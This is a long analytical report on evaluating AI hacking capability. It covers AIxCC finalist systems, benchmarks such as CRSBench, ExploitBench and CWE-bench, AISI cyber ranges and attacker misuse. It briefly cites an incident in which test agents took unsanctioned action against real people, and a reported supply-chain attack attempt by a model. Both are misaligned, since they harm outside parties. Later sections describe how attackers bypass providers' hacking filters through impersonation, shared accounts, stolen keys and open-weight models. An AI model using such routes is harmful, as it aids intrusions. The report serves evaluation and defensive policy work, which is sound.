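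In the study, GPT-5.6 Sol was worse at patching inside Buttercup than in a general agent. The study didn't test the systems with the models the teams designed them for, so its results don't show whether GPT-5.6 Sol made Buttercup better than it was with Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1, or by how much.

### What nobody has tried yet

PatchBench's result may not apply to finding flaws. A patching system depends on its model for almost everything, so restrictions on the model directly reduce the score. When a system searches for flaws, its fuzzers keep working even if the model performs badly. The hybrid found 12 extra flaws, and 13 challenges in FuzzingBrain-Bench went unsolved, so a finalist system might still help.

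Weaker models might gain more than strong ones, as they did in Galea Curmi and Wilde's study. In the CRSBench test, Claude Code with Haiku 4.5 missed more than half of the 51 flaws, so a finalist system could raise the score a lot. No published test has tried pairing the two.

The redesigned FuzzingBrain doesn't settle the question either, because its developers changed the system and the models at the same time. But this is now easier to test, because CRSBench can run the finalists' bug-finding software that is in OSS-CRS. The published CRSBench evaluation cost about $31,000, a third of it for computing.

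For now, people starting new work in this area are more likely to begin with a general agent. The starter kit for CSAW's *Cyber Reasoning Challenge*, which uses Team Atlanta's evaluation infrastructure, gives students two working systems to build on, one based on Codex and the other on Claude Code.

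## How can the system's contribution be separated from the model's?

Separating the system's contribution from the model's takes five sets of runs on the same flaws. An evaluator would test an old model and a new one in a simple agent, such as Claude Code with a short prompt, then test both inside a finalist system, and then run that system with its model switched off.

Let S(h, m) be the success rate of model *m* in elicitation harness *h*, here the share of flaws found in an average run. Three calculations follow:

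- The system's gain for a model is S(system, m) − S(simple, m).
- The model's gain within the system is S(system, m) − S(system, none).
- The interaction is the new model's system gain minus the old model's, or [S(system, new) − S(simple, new)] − [S(system, old) − S(simple, old)].

Suppose the five results came out like this (the numbers are invented):

| | Old model | New model | No model |
|---|---|---|---|
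| Simple agent | 30% | 75% | – |
| Finalist system | 50% | 80% | 40% |

The system adds 20 percentage points for the old model and 5 for the new one, so the interaction is −15 points. Within the system, the old model adds 10 points to what the fuzzers find alone, and the new model adds 40. An evaluator who saw only the old model's 50% result with the system would give the model far too much credit, because the fuzzers alone find 40%.

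If the system gain is positive, a test with the simple agent alone underestimates the model. If it is negative, the system reduces the model's performance and the simple agent gives the better estimate. When the model's gain within the system is close to zero, the score mostly measures the fuzzers. This gain could also be negative if the model's work takes processor time away from fuzzing that would have found more.

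If the interaction is positive, stronger models gain more from the system, so evaluators would need it more as models improve. If it is negative, stronger models gain less, although the system may still help them a little, as in the example.

An interaction can also be negative just because the test has become too easy. If the simple agent finds 95% of the flaws, no system can add more than 5 percentage points. One check is to compare odds, the ratio of successes to failures. In the example, the system multiplies the old model's odds by 2.3 and the new model's by 1.3, so the interaction is still negative. Testing on harder flaws would be better.

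### Which of the five results exist

No published study has all five results for a finalist system. Sheng and colleagues come closest on finding flaws. They tested the redesigned FuzzingBrain V2 on the final's 40 planted flaws in C, and also ran Claude Code with the same main model. Zhang and colleagues provide a result without a model, because their laboratory fuzzing used a component from Atlantis that doesn't need one.

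| Set-up | Main model | Found, of 40 | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| FuzzingBrain V2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 36 | Right fuzz target given, up to 4 hours and $400 |
| Atlantis's fuzzing component | None | 30 | Right fuzz target given, three runs of up to 6 hours |
| Atlantis | 2025 models | 29 | Competition |
| Claude Code | Claude Opus 4.5 | 26 | Right fuzz target given, up to 2 hours with a person's guidance |
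| FuzzingBrain V1 | 2025 models | 14 | Competition |

FuzzingBrain V2 found 10 more flaws than Claude Code, a system gain of 25 points. That gap is too large to be explained by which flaws happened to be in the test, but most of the conditions favoured V2. It had more time on full scans, and its developers had already competed on these flaws, so they may have designed V2 with those flaws in mind. Claude Code's main advantage was that a person guided it.

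Plain fuzzing found 30 of the flaws, so the models in V2 may have added only about six. Fuzzing also found more flaws than Claude Code here, but in CRSBench, Claude Code found three times as many as the fuzzer. CRSBench used a newer model, longer trials and many more Java flaws. A simple agent's score therefore also depends heavily on the test conditions, so an evaluator can't reuse one from another study.

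The new models and the new design explain only part of the improvement from 14 flaws to 36. The first version also broke down during the final and, according to Sheng and colleagues, submitted nothing after the third day.

For patching, PatchBench provides two of the five results. With GPT-5.6 Sol, Buttercup scored 15.5 points lower than OpenHands. Calculating the interaction between system and model would require testing both systems with a 2025 model as well. The result without a model is zero, because no finalist system can write patches without one.

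The FuzzingBrain team has also compared models inside its original system. Sheng and colleagues describe a leaderboard that runs one model at a time on 36 challenges from the practice rounds. Each run uses one machine for one hour, with the right fuzz target and an analysis of the code supplied in advance. The team also removed the parallel strategies to focus on the model. The leaderboard ranks models inside this cut-down system, but it can't show what the system adds because it has no simple agent for comparison.

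Combining existing results can mislead when most models have been tested in only one set-up. Bulut (2026), in *Model or Scaffold?*, analysed 166 public runs of SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing ordinary software bugs. Across all runs, the model accounted for 53% of the variation in ability and the scaffold, meaning the software around the model, for 38%. But 93 of the 111 models had run in only one scaffold, so the data could hardly separate the two. In the 35 runs where models and scaffolds properly overlapped, the model's share was 81% and the scaffold's 14%, though with wide uncertainty. These scaffolds don't usually include a tool, such as a fuzzer, that can succeed without the model, so the system's share could be larger in flaw-finding.

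### A worked example

The CRSBench counts can illustrate the arithmetic. Claude Code found 244 of 304 flaws, and the fuzzer found six that Claude Code missed. Treat the two together as a very simple system:

S(agent and fuzzer) − S(agent) = 250/304 − 244/304 = 6/304, or about 2 percentage points.

OpenSSF gave each entry its own 16 processor cores, so the combination had a larger budget than a single entry, with twice the hardware and up to twice the running time. The extra money could have bought more agent runs instead. CRSBench's computing cost about 4 cents per processor-hour, so a full eight-hour fuzzing run cost about $5. Three such runs cost roughly as much as one more Claude Code trial, which used $17 of model credit on average.

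The published totals don't show whether a fourth Claude Code trial would have found more than six new flaws, so at equal cost the fuzzer's gain could be positive or negative. Claude Code had three trials on each of the 244 flaws it found, or 732 in all. OpenSSF reports that 579 succeeded, so about 153 failed. Each flaw found in only one trial accounts for two of those failures, so there can be at most 76 such flaws, or about 25 per trial. A fourth trial would be expected to add fewer new flaws than that, but the number could be 2 or 20.

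Adding up the separate results also can't show the combination doing worse than the agent alone, because the total includes everything the agent found. A real system can do worse, because it has to divide its resources. It can also do better if the fuzzer and the agent share seeds.

Both set-ups faced the same 304 flaws, so the sampling uncertainty in the difference between their scores depends on the six flaws where their results differ. With p = 6/304, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/304), or about 0.8 percentage points. The 95% Wilson interval, which suits small counts, runs from 0.9 to 4.2 points. Treating the two scores as independent samples would give a standard error of 3.2 points, which is four times too large.

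Even the correct interval is probably too narrow. The 304 flaws come from 117 benchmarks, and flaws in the same project tend to be easy or hard for similar reasons. The interval also leaves out random variation between runs.

The same method shows how many flaws an evaluator would need. Suppose 10% of all the flaws are found only by the system and 5% only by the simple agent, so the system's gain is 5 points. The standard error would be about 4.8 points on the final's 63 flaws, making the gain indistinguishable from zero, and 2.2 points on 304 flaws. The interaction is the difference between two such gains, so its standard error would be about 1.4 times as large.

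### Making the comparison fair

All five sets of runs need the same limits on money, time and processors. The model gateway can enforce the spending limit, but hardware also affects results, even for a simple agent. Anthropic's *Quantifying Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evals* reports a 6-point difference in scores between the most and least generous hardware settings on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of agents working in a terminal.

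Equal hardware limits don't guarantee equal use of the hardware. A finalist system keeps all 16 cores busy with fuzzing, while a simple agent may leave most idle as it waits for the model. The evaluator has to decide whether the agent may start a fuzzer. In FuzzingBrain-Bench, Sheng and colleagues prevented agents from fuzzing the program used for scoring, because the score would otherwise depend on how long the model could fuzz. Their rule helps isolate the model's own reasoning, but in the five-part experiment it would exaggerate the system's gain, because anyone using a general coding agent can let it run a fuzzer.

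Repeated runs are essential because the differences of interest are small. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus) collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified and found that a single-run score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run was picked. A 2-point gain from one run of each set-up would therefore be very weak evidence that the system helps. Repeating every combination of model and system also makes it possible to distinguish a real interaction between the two from luck, as *MedicalHarness* (2026) does for medical tasks.

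The evaluator also has to choose how to count repeated trials. In CRSBench, Claude Code beat the fuzzer by 54 points when finding a flaw in any of three trials counted, but by only 38 points in an average trial. The fuzzer found nearly the same flaws every time, so extra trials helped it less. The average is better for comparing set-ups, but the best-of-three figure may be closer to what a patient attacker could achieve, so both are worth reporting.

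With three trials per flaw and CRSBench's limit of $30 per trial, the four sets of runs that use a model would cost at most about $110,000 in model credits. A large AI developer or a government institute could afford that, but $30 per trial might be too little for a system designed for the competition's budget.

Each combination of model and scaffold also needs equal tuning. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) notes that teams choose their model and scaffold together, so the scaffold's apparent effect includes the work of matching the two. The result of running a new model in an unmodified finalist system therefore depends on the system's age as well as its design. An evaluator could allow the same number of working days to tune each combination, using flaws that are not in the test. Untuned results are still useful because they show what someone without time to tune the system would get.

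Published flaws can distort the comparison in two ways. A newer model may have memorised the answers, which would raise its scores in both set-ups and leave the system less room to help. An agent may also look up the answers during the test. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, found that 63% of Claude Opus 4.8's successes on SWE-bench Pro came from retrieving the fix. The model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0% when Cursor hid the projects' histories and restricted internet access. A simple agent with an open terminal can look up answers more easily than a finalist system with narrow tools, so it could score higher by copying and make the system seem to hold the model back. Newly written flaws, kept offline and without the project's history, would prevent both problems.

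A result from one kind of flaw may not apply to another. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026), which measured models' safety rather than their hacking ability, found that the effect of a scaffold depended strongly on the benchmark. Evaluators should therefore report results for C and Java separately, and results for full scans separately from those for delta scans.

### When a broken build looks like a weak model

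A failed build and a weak model can both result in no PoV. Suppose a model can find 60 of 100 flaws in either set-up, but the finalist system can't build the projects that contain 20 of the flaws. If those 20 are no easier or harder than the rest, the system scores 0.8 × 60%, or 48%. The system then appears to lower the model's score by 12 points, although the model had no chance to find those 20 flaws.

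Losses of this size could happen in practice. Wireshark contained 12 of the final's 63 planted flaws, so a system whose disk filled up while compiling it could lose up to 19 points before its model had read any code.

To tell these cases apart, an evaluator needs a log of whether, in each run, the system built the project, started the fuzz target, received an answer from the model, and tested the model's PoV. The evaluator can then report both the 48% that a user would experience and the 60% that the model achieved when the system worked.

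Evaluators often leave out failed runs. Epoch AI, a research group, notes that OpenAI tested o3 and o4-mini on only 477 of SWE-bench Verified's 500 tasks because of infrastructure problems. But an evaluator who drops a flaw from the system's results must also drop it from the simple agent's results. Otherwise the system could be tested on an easier set of flaws, because large projects are more likely to break a build and their flaws may also be harder to find.

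Some failures happen after the model has succeeded. Slides by O2 Lab, the research group behind FuzzingBrain, describe a practice round in which several strategies saved their PoVs under the same file name. Failed attempts overwrote successful ones, and the system submitted the wrong files. Sheng and colleagues report that in the final, a missing parameter made FuzzingBrain's patch checks crash silently, so it submitted many patches without testing them. They never found out why the system stopped submitting on the fourth day, because most of the logs were on cloud machines that disappeared after the competition.

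Even the results file can be wrong. Bulut found a run of Gemini 3 Pro with a reported score of 69.6% whose detailed results marked every task as unsolved. Comparing the score with the detailed results exposed the error, but an evaluator with only the detailed file might have concluded that the model couldn't solve any of the tasks.

Before the experiment, it helps to run a known PoV for each flaw through every part of the system that doesn't need a model. If the system rejects the PoV, the fault can't be the model's. This check would have exposed the checker that ran PoVs for the systemd flaw only once. It also catches faulty test questions, which may be common. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro are broken.

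In the run without a model, the evaluator needs to check that the system keeps fuzzing, because it may stop when its requests to the model fail. If it stops, the evaluator would record a very low S(system, none) and credit the model with everything the fuzzers normally find.

### Which parts of the system help

The five results treat the system as a single block. Finding out which parts matter takes ablation, which Sheng and colleagues carried out on FuzzingBrain V2 with the 40 flaws in C:

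| Component removed | Flaws found |
|---|---|
| None | 36 |
| Fuzzer running in the background | 35 |
| Agent that checks suspected flaws | 30 |
| Division of the code into areas to search | 29 |
| Tools that show what the program did with an input | 28 |
| Fuzzer that tests and varies the model's own attempts | 19 |

The background fuzzer was credited with 21 of the 36 flaws the full system found, but removing it reduced the total by only one. Other parts of the system found the rest of those 21, though more slowly. Successful delta scans took 24 minutes on average instead of 12. Crediting each flaw to the component that finds it first can therefore greatly overstate what that component adds.

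The losses from the five removals add up to 39 flaws, more than the full system found. The components depend on each other, so we can't add up their separate contributions. For example, a good list of suspected flaws is little use if the system can't test the model's attempts to trigger them.

Sheng and colleagues ran these tests with Claude Opus 4.5 as the main model, and a stronger model might need different components. Without the checking agent, the system found one flaw that the full version had missed. If that happened often with a newer model, removing the agent would improve the score. An evaluator should repeat the ablation with each model.

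## What do safety evaluators use now?

The best-documented hacking tests of 2026 give the model a computer with general tools, a goal and a large budget, and let it plan the work. The teams that built the finalist systems instead decided many of the steps in advance.

It is unclear whether any major evaluator has tried a finalist system or OSS-CRS in a safety assessment. These evaluators include AISI, its US counterpart (the Center for AI Standards and Innovation), Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They don't publish everything they do, so the absence of these systems from their public reports wouldn't show that they haven't tried them. But some of their tests, and two recent academic and industry benchmarks, are public in enough detail to work out where a finalist system would fit.

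### AISI's simulated networks

AISI tests whether a model can take over a company's network from start to finish, using simulated networks called cyber ranges. One of them, The Last Ones, has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to finish it. Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6. The technology news site The Decoder reports that AISI allowed 100 million tokens and that performance was still improving at that limit. A later version of Mythos Preview also solved a simulated industrial control system in 3 of 10 attempts, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*.

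AISI then built harder ranges. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) covers the hardest so far, which has stronger defences and no planted way in. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes the set-up. The model starts on a computer running Kali Linux, a version of Linux with standard hacking tools. It can reach the company's network but has no login details. Its only instruction is to obtain the scrambled form of an administrator's password from the research division, which would give it control of that division's Windows machines.

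GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. Its median run took 15.4 hours, used 73 million tokens and cost $168. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, at a median cost of $429. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. The two Astra models ran experiments on the defences and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen models do in its earlier ranges. A fixed sequence of subtasks like Buttercup's would have given them little opportunity to do this.

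AISI ran the test without the cyber safeguards that OpenAI applies in public use. CyberScoop quotes the institute as saying it had routinely disabled such filters and allowed internet access in its cyber testing. For Zero Energy, it kept the filters off but cut off internet access, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). It may have cut off access because of an earlier evaluation, described in AISI's *Incident Report*, in which agents took "sustained, unsanctioned action" against real people and organisations. An agent with internet access could download Buttercup itself, but in an offline test the evaluator has to install it beforehand.

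AISI calls the Zero Energy results "a floor, not a ceiling", as Thesis9 reports, and says that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts. Zorz adds that AISI expects better scaffolding, bigger budgets or human guidance to improve results. But the test was also easier than a real attack, because a misconfigured router let the models pose as machines already inside the network and no security team was watching for intruders. So the results may understate what the models could do with better tools and overstate how easily they would get into a well-guarded company.

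Evaluators may also have little time. *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November. OpenAI published its own safety report on the model on 17 November. Four days is enough to run a new model in a finalist system that already works, but probably not enough to rewrite the system's prompts for that model and check whether the changes helped.

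A finalist system could do very little in Zero Energy anyway. The targets mostly run Windows, whose source code Microsoft doesn't publish, so the system would have nothing to compile. Much of taking over a network is also stealing passwords and exploiting insecure settings, which sanitizers don't detect. If the company ran an open-source service written in C, the agent could give its code to Atlantis. At best, Atlantis would return a file or message that crashes the service, and the agent would still have to turn the crash into access.

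### From a crash to a working attack

ExploitBench suits a finalist system better, but only for the early stages. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) tests whether models can turn a known flaw into a working attack on V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. The model receives V8's source code, ready-made builds with and without the flaw, a short description of the flaw, and the patch that fixed it. It can run commands, read and write files, and submit any number of attempts for grading. It has 300 turns, each with some thinking and one tool use.

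Lee and Brumley limit turns instead of spending because token prices differ between models. They also avoid a time limit because it would penalise a model whose provider is slow that day. In a similar benchmark, ExploitGym, some models got about eight times as many turns as others within the same two hours. A turn limit isn't perfectly neutral either, since one model may think for much longer in a single turn than another.

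Many security benchmarks count a crash as success. Lee and Brumley instead set 16 goals in five stages, and a finalist system could help with only the first two stages:

| Stage | Goals | What the model has to do | Could a finalist system help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach the flaw | 2 | Run the function and lines that the patch changed | Yes |
| Trigger it | 3 | Cause a crash, a sanitizer report, or a different outcome from the fixed version | Yes |
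| Gain control inside V8 | 4 | Read and write chosen data within the memory area that V8 fences off | No |
| Get past the fence | 5 | Find out where the program keeps things in memory, and read and write anywhere | No |
| Take over | 2 | Redirect the program and run the attacker's own code | No |

The first two stages resemble the competition's delta scans, except that the model sees the change that fixed the flaw rather than the one that introduced it. An evaluator would first have to package V8 in the OSS-Fuzz format with a suitable fuzz target. Even then, a perfect PoV would meet only 5 of the 16 goals.

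The system would be most useful for flaws that a model can reach but not trigger. The eight publicly available models in the study reached the patched code for nearly every flaw, but they rarely caused a crash when the flaw was in V8's just-in-time compiler, which turns JavaScript into machine code while the program runs. Fuzzing might help there, but random changes to a JavaScript program mostly produce invalid JavaScript, so a model would probably have to write the seeds, the inputs that the fuzzer starts from.

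Lee and Brumley also measured how much the elicitation harness matters. They ran models with the basic tools, then with coaching during the task, and then in the developer's own command-line agent. With the basic tools, GPT-5.5 redirected V8's execution for one flaw, and in OpenAI's agent it also ran its own code. No other public model got that far in any set-up. Claude Mythos Preview, which was not public, ran its own code for 18 of the 41 flaws with the basic tools. The model therefore mattered far more than which of these three set-ups it ran in, but none of the three resembled a finalist system with its own fuzzers.

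Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* notes that some sceptics pointed to a range of cyber benchmarks on which GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview are about equal. ExploitBench does show a gap between the two models, but counting only whether a model reached the flawed code would have hidden most of it.

GPT-6 Astra has since achieved a perfect score on the public version of ExploitBench, according to Gooding's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. A better elicitation harness can't raise a perfect score, so evaluators would need harder flaws or a tighter limit on turns to measure how much the harness helps the strongest models.

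### Flaws that don't crash anything

Many web flaws never make a program fail. For example, if a file server chooses which file to send based on a name the user types, someone could type a name that leads to a private folder. The server would send the private file and keep running normally, so a sanitizer that looks for memory errors would detect nothing. Some Java sanitizers can detect this trick, but no general-purpose sanitizer can detect when a customer is shown an invoice they shouldn't be able to see.

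*CWE-bench* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues, 2026) tested models on a much wider range of flaws than AIxCC did. Its 250 tasks use new flaws inserted into real open-source projects in eight programming languages. The model receives the project and a description of what an attacker might want, but no hint about what the flaw is or where to look. It has to find the flaw and repair it without breaking anything else.

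The researchers ran eleven models in general coding agents, including Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode. Each model had four attempts at each task, with an hour per attempt and no internet access. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, repairing 67% of the flaws in an average attempt and 79% in at least one of the four. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash repaired 58% in an average attempt, at 4 cents per attempt compared with $1.85 for Opus 5.5. The researchers counted refusals, such as those caused by safety filters, as failures. A model that often refuses could therefore score below its real ability. AISI avoids this problem by having the filters switched off.

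Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues also compared how many of the ten main categories of web security risk listed by the non-profit OWASP are covered by several benchmarks. CWE-bench covers all ten, while PatchBench covers one.

A finalist system could work on the C and Java tasks whose flaws a sanitizer can detect, if it had suitable builds and fuzz targets. But general agents already do well on some of those tasks. Opus 5.5 repaired 75% of the flaws in C and C++. Fuzzing with sanitizers would seldom help with two of the hardest groups of flaws, which concern logins and the handling of requests from untrusted users. In each group, the best model repaired just under 60% of the flaws.

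There is more room for improvement on real targets with no planted flaws. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, reports results on FrontierCyber, a set of challenges that use real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra found and exploited several previously unknown flaws that GPT-5.6 Sol had missed, but most of the medium and hard challenges remained unsolved. If the target's source code is public, a finalist system could search for crashes while the model works on other routes. It could not do this on hardware or closed software, because it would have no source code to build.

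### OpenAI's pipeline for Linux

OpenAI's pipeline for finding flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, is the closest of the laboratories' own tools to a finalist system. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root*, published in November 2026, describes using it to search for flaws that let an ordinary user take full control of a computer. Two kinds of agent, which OpenAI calls scouts and analysts, look for the flaws. Later stages check that each flaw is real, assess whether an attacker could exploit it, and write a patch.

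In one run, the pipeline validated 948 of these flaws and wrote patches for them. The run used an unreleased model specialised in hacking, and its agents produced a working attack for every flaw, according to Kovacs (2026), in *AI Agents Got Root on Linux via 948 Kernel Flaws*. Model use cost $1.2 million, or about $1,280 per flaw. The full cost was probably higher, because OpenAI's figure excludes computing, which was the larger expense in the AIxCC final.

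Radar Digital's *OpenAI generates 948 root exploits on Linux for US$ 1.2 million* (2026) reports that the pipeline reproduced 1,724 vulnerabilities in isolated environments before narrowing the results to 948. The other 776 may include duplicates and flaws that the agents could trigger but not exploit.

The pipeline's stages follow much the same order as a finalist system's, plus an exploitation stage. OpenAI evidently thought that even a very strong model needed a lot of supporting software for a job this large.

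An earlier search of the same kernel with a general coding agent suggests why. *Claude Code Found a Linux Vulnerability Hidden for 23 Years* describes a researcher using Claude Code to find an old flaw in the kernel's file-sharing code, along with several hundred other possible flaws. The researcher had not reported the others because a person still had to check each one, and the researcher didn't want to send the maintainers "potential slop". Checking possible flaws had become slower than finding them. OpenAI's pipeline automates much of that checking, which may be where the engineering helps most.

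Trail of Bits, the company behind Buttercup, has also built a new pipeline around OpenAI's models. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* explains that the pipeline starts from flaws other people have published and searches for similar mistakes elsewhere. Agents then judge the candidates, the software removes duplicates, and security engineers confirm the strongest ones by hand. Trail of Bits found the models especially good at recognising variants of old flaws. Once it had stronger models, the company chose a quite different way to search from Buttercup's, which starts mainly from fuzzing, but it kept the filtering and the removal of duplicates.

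OpenAI also reports that stronger models find more vulnerabilities, but the total of 948 doesn't show how much of the success came from the model and how much from the pipeline. To measure that, OpenAI would have to give a simple agent the same model, the same kernel and another $1.2 million, or run both the agent and the pipeline on a smaller sample of the kernel's code.

### Mythos Preview in a simpler set-up

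Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview relied more on repeated attempts than on an elaborate pipeline. In one experiment, Anthropic had Opus 4.6 try several hundred times to write working attacks for flaws that it had found in Firefox's JavaScript engine, and the model succeeded only twice. When Anthropic repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it produced 181 working attacks and gained partial control in 29 more cases. These attacks ran in a stand-alone version of the engine, so they did not have to get past the browser's other defences.

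Anthropic ran the same experiment both times, so the new model probably accounts for most of the improvement. This is much better evidence of how much a stronger model helps than OpenAI's single total, but it covers only the exploitation of already known flaws.

The Firefox results also show that evaluators can learn little about attacks from a test that ends with a PoV. Opus 4.6 found most of the flaws in CRSBench, yet almost never turned a flaw into a working attack. Anthropic had described it as "far better at identifying and fixing vulnerabilities than at exploiting them". An evaluator who used only a finalist system would have judged Opus 4.6 very capable, and might have seen only a modest improvement in Mythos Preview.

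Anthropic also used repetition to find new flaws. It ran Mythos Preview about a thousand times on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for a total of under $20,000. The runs produced several dozen findings, the most serious of which was a flaw in the code that handles network connections. Repetition is a cheap form of elicitation, at less than $20 per run, and needs little engineering, but someone still has to check the findings.

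Anthropic says it regularly runs its models on roughly a thousand open-source projects. Of all the tests described here, this would be the easiest to add a finalist system to. Projects that already have OSS-Fuzz builds and fuzz targets would need little preparation, so Anthropic could run the same model on a sample of them with and without Atlantis. It would still need a separate test, like the one on Firefox, to find out which crashes the model could turn into attacks.

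## Can attackers use the released systems with newer models?

An attacker with some engineering skill could probably run one of the released systems with a newer model, because the code is public and the licences allow any use. The system would search open-source C or Java code for crashes. There appears to be no confirmed case of criminals or governments doing this, and the AI hacking tools they are known to use do quite different tasks.

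### What an attacker would get, and what would be missing

The system would give the attacker a PoV and sometimes a diagnosis of the flaw. How useful these are depends on the kind of flaw. Zhang and colleagues report that the planted flaws in the final covered 34 types of weakness. One type was command injection, which lets an outsider make a program run commands of their choice. A PoV for such a flaw is already close to an attack. But six flaws in PDFBox, a Java library for PDF files, only made the program hang or run out of memory. An attacker might use one of these to take a service offline, but not to get into it.

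Memory errors fall in between. The attacker has to turn the crash into control of the program, and do so reliably on computers that each arrange their memory differently. Attacking a well-defended program may also require several flaws. The Hacker News' *Researchers Used a Public OpenAI Model* (2026) describes how XBOW, a security company, used a publicly available model to build a working attack on the Chrome browser in six days. XBOW had to combine three flaws, all of which Google has since fixed, to run its own code on a Windows computer.

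The attacker also needs a victim whose software will accept the input. Other code in a finished product may reject the PoV before it reaches the flaw. The product may also never call the faulty function, or it may contain an older version of the library without the flaw. The finalist systems can't help with these problems, and they don't look for vulnerable computers on the internet, steal passwords or move from one machine to another.

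A strong newer model could do some of the missing work outside the finalist system. Claude Mythos Preview, for example, wrote working attacks for known Firefox flaws. However, XBOW judged the model excellent at finding flaws but less effective at exploiting them, according to *AI’s ‘middle class’ has gotten dramatically better at hacking* (Johnson, 2026).

### Skill, computing and money

Running a finalist system takes more skill than using a general coding agent. Even with one of the standalone versions, an attacker has to supply a project in OSS-Fuzz format with a suitable fuzz target, then judge which crashes are dangerous.

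Computing and money are smaller obstacles. The cheap options are the laptop version of Buttercup and the $50 Atlantis campaigns. The seven teams' total spending in the final was much higher, at about $14,000 for each previously unknown flaw they found. That figure overstates the cost to an attacker, because it also covers finding the planted flaws and writing patches. An organised criminal group could afford either approach.

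### How providers restrict hacking requests

Access to a strong model is harder to predict. OpenAI's public models have filters that block most requests related to hacking, but approved security professionals can get versions with fewer filters through a programme called Daybreak. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI expands Daybreak cybersecurity research program* (2026) describes two levels of access that OpenAI added in August 2026, and gives the share of advanced hacking requests that the model completed at each level:

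| Access | Intended use | Requests completed |
|---|---|---|
| Public GPT-5.6 Sol | General | 1.5% |
| Daybreak Blue | Scanning code for flaws, testing patches, analysing malware | 2% |
| Daybreak Red, with GPT-5.6-Cyber | Also checking whether a flaw can be exploited | 95% |

The percentages come from OpenAI's own test, which can't consist mainly of requests to find or patch flaws, because Daybreak Blue, which OpenAI offers for this work, completed only 2%. A finalist system's requests are mostly for finding and patching flaws, so the public model might refuse far fewer of them than the 1.5% suggests.

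Even occasional refusals could keep an automated system from producing a PoV. Suppose it needs 20 successful requests in a row, and the provider refuses 5% of requests at random. The chance that all 20 succeed is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. Real refusals are less random, since a filter might block every request about one flaw and none about another. Refusals wouldn't stop the fuzzers.

The systems divide their work into small tasks, so individual requests look harmless. A request for a script that produces a picture file, for example, resembles ordinary programming. But each finalist system sent tens or hundreds of thousands of requests during the final, and its prompts are now public. A provider that looked at all the activity on an account could therefore recognise the pattern, at least until someone rewrote the prompts.

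Attackers already send automated requests on a large scale. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) describes a North Korean group, APT45, that sent thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known flaws and check exploits. Other groups posed as security experts to get past refusals, shared pools of accounts, or used scripts to open and cancel premium accounts. Google disables the accounts it catches, but doesn't say in the report how often these methods work.

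Attackers can also steal access to models. According to Google Threat Intelligence Group, criminals hid password- and key-stealing software in LiteLLM, the model gateway that five of the finalist systems use, in March 2026. A defender who ran Atlantis with an affected copy of LiteLLM could have had the keys to a paid model account stolen. OpenAI planned to require physical security keys for Daybreak from September and to monitor accounts for unauthorised use, partly to guard against stolen logins.

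OpenAI's restricted models are only slightly more capable than its public ones. *OpenAI Expands Daybreak to Help Defenders Patch Flaws* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that an earlier restricted model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, scored 85.6% on a test of reproducing known flaws, and the ordinary GPT-5.5 scored 81.8%. The public model's filters therefore limit attackers much more than any lack of capability does, and an attacker who got around them would have nearly all of the restricted model's capability.

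Anthropic started a comparable programme, Project Glasswing, in April 2026. If such controls work, approved defenders can run the same released code as attackers, but with a model that refuses fewer requests. GPT-5.6-Cyber still refuses some, such as requests to find weak points in live systems. These refusals would rarely interrupt a finalist system, which works on a private copy of the source code, but they could stop an attacker who then moves on to a live system.

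### Open-weight models as a way around the controls

An attacker who runs an open-weight model on their own hardware avoids all of these controls. The developer can't monitor or withdraw a downloaded model. The remaining question is how much ability the attacker gives up by using such a model.

In CRSBench's find-and-fix test, the open-weight GLM-5.1 solved 35 of 51 flaws and Claude Opus 4.6 solved 42. But attackers don't need the fixes, and the models were closer on finding alone, where GLM-5.1 found 43 flaws and Opus 4.6 found 47. OpenSSF reports that a finding trial cost $2.11 with GLM-5.1 and $10.91 with Opus 4.6, so an attacker could run five GLM-5.1 trials for the price of one Opus 4.6 trial.

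Open-weight models have improved since then. In August 2026, Johnson reported that the cheaper models XBOW tested, including GLM-5.2, now perform strongly on many hacking tasks. Six months earlier, such models had struggled with moderately complex tasks. Albert Ziegler, XBOW's head of AI, told Johnson that cheap models can now overtake expensive ones when they get more time, whereas an open model on a long task used to "just get lost". Johnson gives no score for GLM-5.2, so the size of the improvement is unclear. Opus 4.6 is also no longer the strongest model to compare it with.

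Running a strong open-weight model usually takes several expensive data-centre processors, far more than a finalist system needs for its fuzzers. Attackers can rent or steal this hardware. In a passage about stolen computing, SiliconANGLE reports that Google observed suspected activity by UNC6508, an allegedly China-linked group, that involved deploying open-weight models.

A finalist system might help these models more than the leading ones, since good tools and prompts helped weaker models most in at least one study of flaw-finding. If so, the release would be most useful with the models that are hardest to control. But GLM-5.1, running in a general agent, missed only eight flaws in the CRSBench test, so a finalist system could have found at most eight more. It could also have lowered the score, as Buttercup and RoboDuck lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's patching score.

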